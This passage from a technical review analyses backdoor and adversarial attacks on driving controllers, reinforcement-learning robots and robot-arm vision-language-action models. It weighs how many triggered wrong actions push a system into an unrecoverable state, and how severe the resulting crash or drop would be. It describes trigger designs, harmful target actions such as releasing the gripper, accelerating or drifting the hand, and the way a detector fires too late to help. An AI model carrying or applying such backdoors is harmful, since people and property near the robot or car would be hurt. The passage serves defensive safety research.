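RSS lets the car do almost anything during the response time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, calls the behaviour in this period arbitrary and takes maximum acceleration as the worst case. A car that keeps its RSS distance can therefore remain safe through a triggered acceleration that ends within the response time. But the response time must also cover real delays in sensing and braking, so if those delays take 0.3 of the 0.5 seconds, only 0.2 seconds remain for a wrong action. The guarantee also requires the car to brake properly afterwards, which a backdoored policy may not do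 while the trigger is still present.

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) simulated a backdoored speed controller driving one car on a ring road among simulated human drivers. The attacker drove the car in front. In the run they describe, the attacker slowed to 2.23 m/s while the controlled car was 2.17 m behind and moving at 3.99 m/s. A clean controller braked at 2.98 m/s² and avoided the collision, while the backdoored one accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and crashed a second later. The attack caused a crash in all 20 runs with different starting traffic.

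The stopping formula shows how much of that second the attack needed. If the front car's speed is steady, $v$ is the closing speed, 1.76 m/s. Braking at 2.98 m/s² would then have used 0.5 m of the gap, leaving 1.65 m. One wrong step of 0.05 seconds would have reduced that margin by 11 cm, so the wrong acceleration had to last about 0.65 seconds before the same braking came too late. It lasted long enough because it kept its own trigger active. The trigger was a combination of speeds and distance, and Wang and colleagues point out that this condition continues to hold as the gap shrinks, until the cars collide.

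In a second crash, on a two-lane version of the road, the controlled car accelerated at only 0.09 m/s². Over one second, the gap between the cars shrank by about 2 m. The acceleration accounted for less than 5 cm of this, and the failure to brake accounted for the rest.

### A dropped object

A released object falls $gt^2/2$ metres in $t$ seconds, where $g=9.81$ m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. It falls 1.2 cm in 0.05 seconds and 4.9 cm in 0.1 seconds. An object released from 0.5 m lands after 0.32 seconds, at 3.1 m/s.

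Re-closing the gripper can help only while part of the object is still between the fingers. Suppose the fingers hold a bottle 5 cm below its top. They lose it after a fall of 5 cm, which takes 0.1 seconds, or two control steps at 20 steps a second. The catch has to come earlier than that because the fingers must also stop a moving bottle. If friction in the renewed grip can support $k$ times the object's weight, it slows the fall at $(k-1)g$. The stopping formula then applies with $v=0$, $u=g$ and $a=(k-1)g$, and the object slides a total of

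$$\frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{gt^2}{2}.$$

With $k=2$, the bottle slides as far after the fingers close as it fell before they closed, so the fingers must close within 0.07 seconds.

The time $t$ runs from the loss of grip to its return, so it includes the time the fingers spend moving. If the fingers open for one step of 0.05 seconds and close at the same speed, the object may be free for about 0.1 seconds. A slow gripper may barely loosen in one step, in which case the object does not fall.

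Whether the gripper closes in time also depends on where the command to close comes from. If a trigger corrupts a single command in an action chunk, the next command closes the gripper without the policy having to detect the fall. A correction that depends on detecting the fall may come too late. The suction arm in *CLAP* waits up to 0.83 seconds for a new observation, which is more than enough time for an object released at half a metre to land.

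An object dropped close to a surface does not need to be caught, because after falling 1 cm it lands at only 0.4 m/s. An object that survives a landing at 1 m/s can fall about 5 cm unharmed.

The arm is therefore in a critical state whenever it holds an object high enough that a fall would break it. The car crosses the band of distances for a one-step error in 0.07 seconds, but an arm that carries a glass at chest height for ten seconds is in a critical state the whole time. If one step is enough to release the glass, the attacker hardly needs to time the trigger. Timing matters more in grasping, because a wrong movement matters most when the hand is close to the object. Robot-arm experiments have measured this effect.

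### Formal definitions of an unrecoverable state

Roboticists have several names for states such as $d<v^2/(2a)$, in which the car can no longer stop in time. Fraichard and Asama proposed the term in *Inevitable collision states*: a robot is in such a state if it will eventually hit an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. Their definition takes into account the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles, which may be moving. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, writes the set of these states as

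$$X_{\text{ric}}=\{x(0):\text{ for every control signal there is a } t>0 \text{ with } x(t)\in X_{\text{obs}}\},$$

where $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$ and $X_{\text{obs}}$ contains the states in which the robot is in collision. In LaValle's example, a point mass with a maximum acceleration of 1 needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop, which is the formula above with $a=1$. A car that has driven into a dead end and can't reverse is outside this set, because it can stand still forever without a collision. Its journey has failed all the same.

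Viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within limits, approaches the boundary from the safe side. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, define the viability kernel of a set $K$ as the states in $K$ from which at least one course of action keeps the system in $K$ forever:

$$\text{Viab}(K)=\{x\in K:\ \exists\,c\ \ \forall t\ge0,\ \ \varphi(t,x,c)\in K\}.$$

Here $c$ is a control signal and $\varphi(t,x,c)$ is the state it leads to from $x$ after time $t$. If $K$ is the set of all collision-free states, the states outside its viability kernel are those from which a collision is inevitable. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* uses this connection to approximate inevitable collision states, but its method can guarantee safety forever only in special cases.

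Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, add an opponent and a time limit. Their backward reachable set contains the states from which the opponent can force a failure within time $T$, whatever the controller does:

$$\mathcal B_T=\{x:\ \exists\,\gamma\ \ \forall c\ \ \exists\,s\in[0,T],\ \ x(s)\in F\}.$$

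$F$ is the set of failures, and $\gamma$ is the opponent's strategy, which may react to the controller's actions so far but not to future ones. The opponent can represent another vehicle or the worst possible disturbance. In the aircraft example, failure means two aircraft coming within five miles of each other. The set extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but hardly behind it, because aircraft always move forward.

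Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call $\mathcal B_T$ a backward reachable tube and reserve "backward reachable set" for the states that lead to failure at exactly the end of the period. The distinction matters for crashes because checking only the final moment would count a car as safe if it had broken through a barrier and come out on the other side before time $T$.

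Without an opponent or a time limit, the tube contains the states from which failure is inevitable. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) identifies the states outside it as the largest set in which a controller can keep the system safe. For the braking car, all these definitions therefore give the same boundary, $d=v^2/(2a)$.

The definitions can differ widely when there is an opponent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by other cars on a multi-lane highway. If the other cars may do anything, the car can't rule out a collision, so a worst-case tube would include ordinary highway driving before any trigger appeared. RSS avoids this by assuming that other drivers behave within reasonable limits. Whether a triggered action has made a state unrecoverable thus depends partly on what the analyst assumes other road users may do.

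The same mathematics applies to an unfinished task, except that the controller tries to reach a set of states instead of avoiding one. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes the set of states from which a controller can reach a target despite the worst disturbance. If there are no disturbances, an arm outside this set can no longer finish in time, even if it hasn't hit or dropped anything.

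These sets are hard to compute for real robots. Mitchell and colleagues calculated theirs on a grid, and the computation required rises exponentially with the number of state variables. In 2005 they could handle up to three variables interactively and four or five slowly. The braking car needs two, gap and speed. An arm with seven joints needs 14, an angle and a speed for each joint, plus any for the object it holds. Bansal and colleagues review ways to split such problems into smaller ones. In *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014) computed such states for mobile robots and gave an example algorithm for stationary surroundings.

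All of these definitions concern whether some control signal could avoid the failure, but a backdoored machine has only the signal its policy produces. Suppose the policy brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 8. At 15 m/s it would normally stop in 28.1 m, but after the half-second error it needs 41.9 m. With a gap of 30 m, the car crashes at nearly 10 m/s. The state after the error was still recoverable, since braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped the car in 24.9 m. A calculation based on the best possible braking can therefore establish that it is too late to recover, but not that the policy will recover when there is still time.

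### Unavoidable failure and permanent damage

An unavoidable failure doesn't always cause lasting damage. A car moving at walking pace (1.4 m/s) 10 cm from a bollard will hit it even if it brakes hard, but at only 0.6 m/s. A robot arm may be too late to catch a falling plastic cup, but it can pick the cup up from the floor. Permanent damage can also occur when the task succeeds, for example when an arm scratches a lens and then puts it in the right place.

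Even when a crash is already unavoidable, a triggered action can make it worse. If a car at 15 m/s is 10 m from a pedestrian, full braking reduces the impact speed to 8.1 m/s (18 mph). If the triggered action makes the car accelerate for half a second before braking, the impact speed is 15.4 m/s (34 mph). Both crashes count equally in an attack success rate based on the number of crashes.

Injury data show how different they are. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, estimates the risks from 202 crashes with pedestrians aged 16 or over:

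| Impact speed | At least moderate injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (8.9 m/s) | 46% | 18% | 1% |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 86% | 67% | 19% |

The half-second error would therefore raise the pedestrian's risk of death from about 1% to nearly 19%, in a crash that would have happened anyway. So a further wrong action in an unrecoverable state leaves the score unchanged only if the score ignores how severe the failure is.

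The first row of the table also describes the car with a 20 m gap, which hits at 8.8 m/s but would have stopped in time without the error. A one-step error has a smaller effect, at worst turning a stop just short of the obstacle into an impact at 4.1 m/s (9 mph) for a car that was travelling at 15 m/s, or 5.8 m/s (13 mph) for one at 30 m/s. Both speeds are below the roughly 15 mph at which IIHS estimates that the risk of serious injury reaches 10%, a common benchmark for a safe crash speed. But the Road Safety Foundation, in *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), accepts that some deaths and life-changing injuries will still occur at speeds chosen by the 10% criterion, and recommends a maximum of 10 mph on British roads with many pedestrians.

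The risk also depends on the striking vehicle. In the IIHS analysis, a US car of median height had a 30% chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian at 27 mph, compared with 62% for a median pickup. RoadSafe reports a British risk of death of 7% at 30 mph and 31% at 40 mph, broadly in line with the American figures for death.

Impact speed is a poorer guide to the risk of death for people inside a car than for pedestrians. In *Relationship between Speed and Risk of Fatal Injury* (2010), Britain's Department for Transport relates a pedestrian's risk of death to the impact speed, but a belted driver's to the change in the car's velocity. If a car hits a parked car of equal weight at 8.8 m/s and the two move on together, each changes speed by 4.4 m/s. If the weights differ, the lighter car changes speed more, and the European Commission notes that its occupants are far more likely to be severely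 injured. Pedestrians, cyclists and moped riders face the greatest risk because they have little mass and hardly any protection.

### Swerving, tyres, delays and other drivers

The braking formula treats the car as a point on a line, so it counts some states as unrecoverable even though steering could still avoid a collision. Moving 2 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds. In that time, a car at 15 m/s covers 13.4 m and one at 30 m/s covers 26.8 m. The distance covered is barely shorter than the stopping distance at the lower speed, but less than half of it at the higher speed. Swerving is therefore most useful at high speed, if there is free space beside the obstacle and the policy can carry out the manoeuvre.

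Tyre friction limits both braking and acceleration. A deceleration of 8 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.8, which is typical of dry asphalt. On ice, the limit may be 1 m/s² in either direction. A car at 15 m/s then needs 112 m to stop, and half a second of wrong acceleration adds 15 m. Heavy vehicles brake less sharply even on good roads. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) to extend UN Regulation 157 to buses and trucks uses a minimum braking performance of 5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 22.5 m from 15 m/s.

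Brakes also take time to build up force. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds 3 m to the stopping distance at 15 m/s, about three times the effect of one wrong step. Because the delay lengthens the stop with or without the error, it mostly moves the band of critical distances further from the obstacle and hardly widens it. A motor or engine that responds slowly may weaken a very short acceleration command, so the one-step figures are probably too high for many cars. They can be too low if the triggered action releases brakes that were already on, because the pressure then has to build up again.

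Other road users complicate the calculation most when the triggered action is braking on a clear road, because a following car may then hit from behind. If a car wrongly brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second and then accelerates at 3 m/s² back to its old speed, the gap to a follower at constant speed shrinks by 3.7 m. This loss grows with the square of the braking time, so one wrong step shrinks the gap by only 3.7 cm. A full second of wrong braking shrinks it by 14.7 m, almost the whole gap that a driver leaves when following one second behind at 15 m/s.

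## Experiments on how many wrong steps make a reinforcement-learning controller fail

In a simulator, researchers can force a wrong action at a chosen step, return control to the policy and observe the result. Most experiments that count wrong steps this way use run-time perturbations rather than backdoors. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) started this line of work with *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which uses the example of Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to return a ball. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the score. The same kind of perturbation at step 84, when the ball was about to arrive, moved the paddle down instead of up, and it missed the ball.

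To find such moments automatically, they measured how strongly the policy prefers its favourite action to its least favourite one:

$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s).$$

They attacked only when $c(s)$ exceeded a threshold. On five Atari games, this lowered the score as much as attacking at every step, with about a quarter as many attacks.

### One wrong step in a racing simulator

The preference $c(s)$ depends only on the policy's output at the current step. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead predicted where a wrong action would lead. They trained a model to forecast the next state from the current state and action, and used it to attack a policy that steered a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. At each step, they used the model to forecast, for each of 200 steering angles, where the car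 would be three steps later if it steered at that angle once and the policy then steered as usual. They attacked if the car's forecast distance from the centre line differed from the forecast without an attack by more than a threshold. This difference measures the state deviation in the direction that takes a car off the track.

A single wrong step was enough to crash the car. With the best threshold, the attacks usually ended in a collision or loss of control. Under Lin's rule, it took about 80 attacked steps, or 20% of a 400-step run, to do as much damage. For this comparison, Sun and colleagues trained a second policy with only seven steering positions, because Lin's rule requires a finite list of actions. Many of the attacks under Lin's rule came in places where they had little effect, so the result doesn't show that the car could survive 79 wrong steps anywhere on the track.

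In the run that Sun and colleagues plot, Lin's rule favoured attacking on a straight, between steps 65 and 95, while their own rule favoured attacking near a corner, between steps 105 and 135. The reward in this task rises with speed along the track and falls with distance from the centre line, so the policy can earn more on a straight and strongly prefers the action that earns it. A brief swerve there still leaves the car with room on both sides and time to steer back. The car is less stable in a corner, as Sun and colleagues point out. The tyres are probably also using much of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for a correction, and the track curves away from a car that stops turning.

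The preference can mislead because a policy can be nearly certain of its choice even when the value difference $V(s)-Q(s,a')$ is tiny. As a made-up example, suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.9 to driving straight ahead on a straight section of track because every other angle is slightly slower. The preference is then about 0.9. In a corner, two neighbouring angles may work equally well and get 0.45 each, so the preference is only about 0.45, even though steering the other way would put the car off the track.

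Sun and colleagues tested their forecasts by carrying out the attacks in the simulator, and report predicting the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks led to a crash. If 80% had been harmless, labeling every attack harmless would have been 80% accurate.

The result is also dated. The policy was a small network that read numerical sensor data and controlled only the steering of a racing car. The experiment is good evidence that one wrong step can be enough to make a controller fail, but weak evidence about how often this would happen in a present-day driving system. Sun and colleagues also don't give the length of a step in TORCS, so we can't convert it into time.

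Their attacker also had more freedom than a backdoor usually provides, because it could choose the worst of 200 angles for each position on the track. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard goal for backdoors in this field as causing the same target action in every state. A backdoor that always steers hard left, for example, would be dangerous at fewer positions on the track.

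### Walking robots and a balancing pole

For other tasks, Sun and colleagues trained a second policy as the attacker and rewarded it for every point that the victim lost. The attacker chose which wrong actions to cause and when, with a budget of one to five steps per run. One wrong step was enough to cause a significant loss of reward in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It took two steps in InvertedPendulum, where a cart balances a pole, three in Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and five in HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot with a front and a back leg. These results are averages over 20 random seeds. The counts are approximate because Sun and colleagues set no numerical threshold for a significant loss and tried no budget larger than five.

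Sun and colleagues also attacked Breakout. Using forecasts of the ball's position, they made the paddle miss with two wrong steps, though one was not enough. In the same game, the backdoored policies of Kiourti and colleagues lost a life only after an average of 20 to 26 triggered states. The two studies used different policies and attacks, but the comparison suggests that most of the wrong actions in the backdoor experiment made no difference.

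### Scattered and continuous triggers

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested policies that had actually been backdoored. The triggered action depends on the state because it imitates what a policy trained to score as badly as possible would do there. Gong and colleagues compared showing the trigger for one step at regular intervals with showing it once for several consecutive steps, starting at a random moment. In a 1,000-step run, one triggered step in every 50 gives 20 in total, the same as one appearance that lasts 20 steps.

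They repeated this with nine training methods on three robots and on Carla-Lane, a simulated lane-keeping task with other traffic. The table gives the average loss of return. A loss of 100% would mean the policy did as badly as the deliberately bad one.

| Task | 20 single steps, spread out | 5 steps in a row | 10 steps in a row | 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 28.3% | 44.2% | 47.8% | 63.2% |
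| Half-Cheetah | 12.9% | 10.5% | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 14.9% | 26.0% | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane | 20.1% | 22.4% | 26.0% | 47.4% |

Carla-Lane runs lasted only about 200 steps, so the spread-out triggers there came every 10 steps. In every task, 20 consecutive wrong steps did at least twice as much damage as 20 spread-out ones. In three of the four tasks, even five consecutive wrong steps did more damage than 20 spread-out ones.

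Twenty wrong steps lowered the Half-Cheetah score almost five times as much when they were consecutive as when they were scattered. Without a trigger, the robot scored an average of 3,847 points, or just under 4 per step. Scattered wrong steps lowered the score by 463 points, or 23 each, which is about what the robot scores in six normal steps. Consecutive wrong steps lowered it by 2,241 points, or 112 each. The policy has 49 steps to correct each scattered error, but when the trigger appears continuously, most of the wrong actions affect a robot whose gait has already been disrupted by earlier ones.

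The triggers alone had little effect on performance. When Gong and colleagues presented the triggers to clean policies at every 20th step, performance fell by only 3.3%, compared with 27.4% for the backdoored policies.

The experiments give returns only for whole runs, with no separate measurement of what the robot did after the trigger ended. For Half-Cheetah, however, the totals imply that about 2,000 points must have been lost after the trigger ended. If the robot had earned nothing for the 20 triggered steps and then carried on as before, it would have lost about 77 points. Running backwards at its normal speed for those steps would have roughly doubled that loss. The robot may have landed on its back or in some other position from which it couldn't run, but the returns can't confirm this. An attack that stopped the robot for good at a random moment would reduce the return by about half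 on average, so a loss of 54% suggests that the robot rarely recovered.

None of the reported settings used a single one-step trigger in a whole run. The scattered triggers allow a rough estimate for Hopper. Suppose each of the 20 steps has the same probability $p$ of bringing the robot down for good, and nothing else lowers the return. The robot then completes an average fraction

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{20}}{20p}$$

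of its run. A loss of 28.3% corresponds to $p\approx0.037$, so an isolated wrong step at an arbitrary moment would make Hopper fall in a little under 4% of cases. Sun and colleagues could do serious damage with one step because their attacker chose the moment and the action. Their policies were different, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they fit a robot that spends most of its time in states where one wrong step does no lasting damage.

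The averages also combine training methods with very different results. Two of the Hopper policies scored almost the same without a trigger, so a tester who looked only at normal runs would have rated them as equals. One was trained by plain imitation and scored 3,544. The other was trained with implicit Q-learning, which also uses rewards, and scored 3,570. The 20 scattered steps lowered the imitation policy's score by 62.5% and the other's by only 12.7%. The imitation policy may have been worse at recovering, as the theory of accumulating errors would predict. But the backdoor may also have worked less reliably in the other policy, and Gong and colleagues don't report how often each policy took the bad action.

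### Tasks that end at a fall

Some of the differences between robots may come from the task rules. In their standard versions, Hopper and Walker2D end when the robot falls, and InvertedPendulum ends when the pole tips too far. A Hopper that falls at step 300 therefore loses the reward for the other 700 steps. Half-Cheetah always runs to the time limit, so a robot that stumbles can get up and continue collecting reward. This fits the counts from Sun and colleagues, in which it took fewer wrong steps to make the controller fail in each of the three tasks that can end early than in Half-Cheetah.

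The paper doesn't explain why those three tasks needed one, two and three steps. Hopper is probably vulnerable partly because it has only one leg, and so no second foot to catch itself with. The length of a step also differs between tasks. Sun and colleagues put it at about 4 milliseconds for all four, but with the standard settings it is 8 milliseconds for Hopper and Walker2D, 40 for InvertedPendulum and 50 for Half-Cheetah. With those settings, five wrong steps in Half-Cheetah would last a quarter of a second, about 30 times as long as the one in Hopper, so the gap between the two robots is wider in seconds than in steps.

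In Gong and colleagues' experiments, a fall probably ended the run early on Hopper and Walker2D, although they give 1,000 steps as the length of a run for all three robots. The standard versions of Hopper and Walker2D give one point for each step in which the robot stays up, so a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about 1,000. The deliberately bad policies scored 252 on Hopper and 137 on Walker2D.

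If so, the comparison between scattered and continuous triggers was not quite equal for these two robots. A Hopper that fell at the third trigger would not have received the other 17. Half-Cheetah doesn't have this problem, and the continuous trigger still did about four times as much damage to it as scattered triggers did. The rule about falls can therefore explain part of the difference between robots, but not why consecutive errors are worse than scattered ones.

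### Lost return and physical harm

A loss of return is a poor measure of harm. Half-Cheetah earns its reward mainly by running forwards, so it can lose the same number of points by stopping, turning round or landing on its head. Gong and colleagues argue that returns do take fatal states into account, because a collision in the driving simulator brings a negative reward and ends the run. But a car can also lose points by leaving its lane, so a 47.4% loss on Carla-Lane could come from a few crashes or from frequent lane departures.

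*UBA-ORL* (2026), an attack on policies trained from recorded data, still treats returns as the way to assess malicious behaviour in sequential decisions. Safe reinforcement learning, the setting of *PNAct* (2025), offers a better starting point because it scores unsafe behaviour separately from the task reward.

### Decision-critical states in newer backdoor research

More recent backdoor studies often refer to critical states or good timing, but usually in relation to training. BadRL, a 2024 attack by Cui, Han and colleagues, plants its backdoor using only the training states it ranks as most important. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimises three things, including timing. Here, timing means the point in training at which the policy has stopped improving at its normal task, regardless of whether a robot is about to fall.

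Both approaches are meant to make the policy take the target action more reliably. On a simulated Hopper trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the *TooBadRL* policy took that action in 98.3% of triggered states and the BadRL policy in 74.3%. Li and colleagues don't count the falls that followed.

Rathbun and colleagues come closer to a physical outcome by choosing a target action that is harmful in itself. In their simulated robot tasks, it sets every motor command to −1, which makes the robot fall over or stop moving. The Hopper policy took this action in 94.1% of triggered states, but they don't report how many such steps it takes to make the robot fall. They also tested a real wheeled Fetch robot that carries a ball to a table. With the trigger present, it turned sharply left, crashed and dropped the ball. This was a demonstration, and they give no crash rate.

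*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* provides the clearest test of critical states on a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3 with a camera and a laser scanner. During training, the attack ranked the steps by the size of their advantage (the estimated return after the action minus the return the policy expected beforehand) and planted the backdoor in the top 5%. In the real-world trials, the robot performed the target behaviour in 83.5% of cases, compared with 51.6% when the attack picked its training steps at random. BadRL, which ranks states differently, reached 57.0%. With TRPO, a different training method, the rates were 76.3% for the new attack and 46.5% for BadRL.

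These results are good evidence that the choice of training states affects how reliably a trigger works. They don't show that a trigger does more damage in a state with a large advantage, because the researchers did not vary the state in which the robot met the trigger. They placed a printed patch on the floor along its route and varied its initial orientation.

The advantage in this study is also that of the action the policy took in training. The damage from a backdoor depends instead on the advantage of the triggered action, which is the value difference with its sign reversed. These two advantages can differ greatly. If the robot makes an unusually good turn in open space, the step has a large advantage, even though driving straight on might also have been safe. In a narrow passage, the policy may take its usual action, with an advantage near zero, while a sudden turn would hit the wall.

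The target behaviours were turning left, turning right, driving straight towards obstacles and stopping. Stopping counts as a success, although stopping a slow robot in an empty room is unlikely to hurt anyone. A single command is also unlikely to cause a crash, because the robot is slow. Its top speed is 0.22 m/s, and the command for driving straight is 90% of that. The reward used in training begins to penalise the robot when it is within 40 centimetres of an obstacle, and the software registers a collision at 16 centimetres. At the commanded speed, the robot takes 1.2 seconds to travel between these two limits. The camera delivers more than 25 images in that time, and the robot moves about 9 millimetres between images.

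## Robot-arm experiments on dropped objects and missed grasps

A robot arm might drop what it is holding after a single wrong command, whereas a slow wheeled robot needs more than a second of wrong commands to reach an obstacle. Xu and colleagues tested the arm case most directly with *DropVLA*, an attack they first published as TabVLA. They trained a backdoor into OpenVLA-7B, an openly available VLA, and ran it on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated tasks in which an arm picks up a bowl and puts it on a plate. When the bowl rose past a set height, a red circle appeared in the corner of the camera image as the trigger for opening the gripper.

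An attack counted as a success if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the trigger appearing. This happened in 98.67% to 99.83% of runs, depending on how much of the training data the attacker had altered, and the average delay was 7 to 9 milliseconds. Each figure is an average over three trained policies. Without the trigger, the policies completed almost as many tasks as a policy with no backdoor.

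The simulator advances in steps of 2 milliseconds, so the 50-millisecond window contains 25 of them. Xu and colleagues call these control steps, but policies on LIBERO normally send one command every 50 milliseconds. The limit of 220 steps per run also fits that rate, since 220 steps of 2 milliseconds would last less than half a second. The window is therefore probably as long as one command, and the result is good evidence that the first command after the trigger appears is nearly always wrong. It is much weaker evidence about the drop, since the bowl would have moved only 1.2 cm by then even in free fall.

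The trigger also stays on after the success, until the object is back below the set height. If a bowl stuck between half-open fingers, the policy would therefore keep commanding the gripper to open. The policy outputs eight commands at a time, and it was trained to open the gripper for eight steps in a row. If the arm executes all eight, the gripper stays open for 0.4 seconds, long enough for an object to fall 78 cm, so one output is probably enough to drop the bowl. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a single command opened the gripper and the next one closed it.

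The closest match to that case uses policies with no backdoor. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) tests whether a policy can pick up an object again after the simulated arm carrying it is made to open both fingers at one scheduled step.

The success rate also leaves out runs in which the arm never lifted the object. This matters little on the tasks used for training, but on LIBERO-Goal, a set of tasks the policies had not trained on, the arm lifted the object in only 134 of 200 runs. The gripper opened on cue in 96.27% of those 134 runs, or about 65% of all 200. The 96.27% figure measures the backdoor's reliability once the arm has lifted the object, so 65% is closer to the risk per attempted task.

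### What happens after the drop

Since the trigger appears soon after lift-off, the object doesn't fall far and probably lands intact. It is then below the set height, so the red circle disappears and the policy's input shows a fairly ordinary scene. If the arm picks the object up again, the circle comes back.

Xu and colleagues don't report how many triggered tasks failed. *TMT* reran the attack on the longer tasks of LIBERO-10, with the word "carefully" in the instruction as a second part of the trigger. The policy completed 94.0% of tasks without the trigger and none with it. After being retrained to ignore the trigger, the same policy completed 95.5% of tasks with it present, so the circle hadn't caused the failures simply by blocking the camera's view.

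*TMT* describes repeated failed attempts to grasp, and in its example sequences the trigger switches on and off several times within a run, so the 0% is not the effect of a single drop. A trigger that returns whenever the arm tries again can keep the arm from ever finishing the task, even if each drop delays it by only a few seconds.

Detecting the attack afterwards would not save a fragile object. *TMT* tested an alarm that monitors the policy's internal activity. On tasks it had not been fitted to, the alarm detected 73.6% of runs with the gripper trigger, on average 5.68 policy outputs after the trigger appeared. At eight commands per output and 20 commands a second, that is about 2.3 seconds, long after a dropped object has landed. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the command to open the gripper before executing it, for example against the forces on the fingers, and delaying it if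 the two are inconsistent.

### Drift during the approach

Opening the gripper can do its damage at once, whereas an error in the hand's position may have to build up. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SILENT DRIFT*, tested a backdoor that pushes the hand off course as it approaches an object. The commands are changes in position, so if the trigger adds an offset $\delta_i$ to each of the $K$ commands in a chunk, the hand ends up away from its intended position by

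$$E=\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\delta_i.$$

An offset of 1 mm per command adds up to 5 cm over a chunk of 50 commands. The simulated hand in LIBERO opens about 8 cm wide, which leaves 1.5 cm on either side of an object 5 cm across, so a 5 cm error would make the hand miss the object.

This example assumes that the robot executes all 50 commands before it uses a new image. On LIBERO it often executes far fewer. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, followed a standard protocol in which π0, the predecessor of π0.5, executes five commands and then replans. At 1 mm per command, the error would be only 5 mm when the robot replans. The *SILENT DRIFT* experiments also used a much larger drift than the example. Its magnitude was set at 0.3 m, and it began when the hand was 0.15 m from the object. The measured failures therefore don't show that 1 mm per command is enough.

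The attack success rate averaged 93.2% on VLA-Adapter, a small VLA with half a billion parameters, and 92.7% on π0. Xu, Shang and colleagues calculate it as

$$\frac{\text{success without trigger}-\text{success with trigger}}{\text{success without trigger}},$$

which removes most of the failures that would have happened anyway. For VLA-Adapter, 93.2% means that the trigger cut task success from 95.3% to about 6.5%.

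They then increased the chunk size from one command to four, which substantially raised the attack's success rate. Larger chunks raised it further until it levelled off, which they attribute to the limited length of LIBERO tasks. A simpler reason may be that the grasp fails whether the hand misses by 5 cm or 10 cm.

The jump from one to four suggests that feedback can correct some of the error even during the attack. The backdoor may also have been less reliable in the policy that output one command at a time. The task results alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

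Frequent observation is not a complete defence. Some robots observe and compute a new chunk of actions at every step, then average the overlapping predictions. Xu, Shang and colleagues prove that such averaging reduces independent random errors but leaves a slowly changing drift almost intact. The drift would survive in these robots because all the predictions share it.

*BadWAM* found a similar build-up of errors over many chunks. Its run-time attack cut one model's success rate from almost 100% to 40–43%, and the failed runs accumulated much larger action errors than the successful ones. The first wrong action did not have to look obviously bad. Because the attack continued throughout each run, the result can't be used to estimate the effect of one wrong chunk.

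### An attack that can start too late

The most informative *SILENT DRIFT* experiment varied the distance from the object at which the trigger first appeared. Starting the trigger in the final approach, at 0.15 m, worked about as well as starting it much earlier or showing it throughout. At 0.05 m, the attack's success rate was low because too little of the approach remained for the drift to build up.

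The shape of the drift makes a late start especially ineffective. In the training data it begins gently, and after a fraction $\tau$ of the attack period the hand has covered a share

$$2\tau^6-6\tau^5+5\tau^4$$

of its final displacement. Suppose that the full drift takes up the last 15 cm of the approach, that the hand moves at constant speed, and that the policy starts this curve afresh when the trigger appears. Starting at 5 cm leaves a third of the time, in which the hand covers only 4% of the displacement. A drift that would have reached 5 cm reaches 2 mm.

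The last few centimetres before a grasp can be critical for one triggered action but not for another. A command to close the gripper 5 cm too early could spoil the grasp immediately, while a sideways drift that starts at the same point hardly matters.

A constant push, which starts abruptly, worked about as well as the gradual drift, so the total displacement seems to matter more than how smoothly it builds up.

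### The claim of irreversible failure

Xu, Shang and colleagues call the final approach the robot's "point of no return" and argue that by the next planning cycle the deviation is too large to recover from. Their experiments measured only whether a simulated task was finished by the end of the run. A hand that closes next to a bowl usually leaves the bowl on the table, where the arm can reach for it again. LIBERO-Spatial runs are usually limited to 220 commands, which gives the arm 11 seconds at 20 commands a second. The state is still recoverable unless the miss comes near the end of that time or knocks the bowl out of reach.

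The policy may still fail to recover, perhaps because the trigger remains in view or because its training included few second attempts. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to remove the trigger after one wrong chunk and let the policy continue, then repeat the test with a controller known to be good at second attempts. *SILENT DRIFT* includes neither of these tests.

Xu, Shang and colleagues' own results also count against the claim. On LIBERO-Goal, VLA-Adapter still completed about 11% of tasks with the trigger present, and they suggest that these tasks offer more opportunities for recovery. The attack's low success rate at 0.05 m is also hard to reconcile with the claim, since a hand that close to the object should be even nearer to any point of no return.

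### Different failures with the same task score

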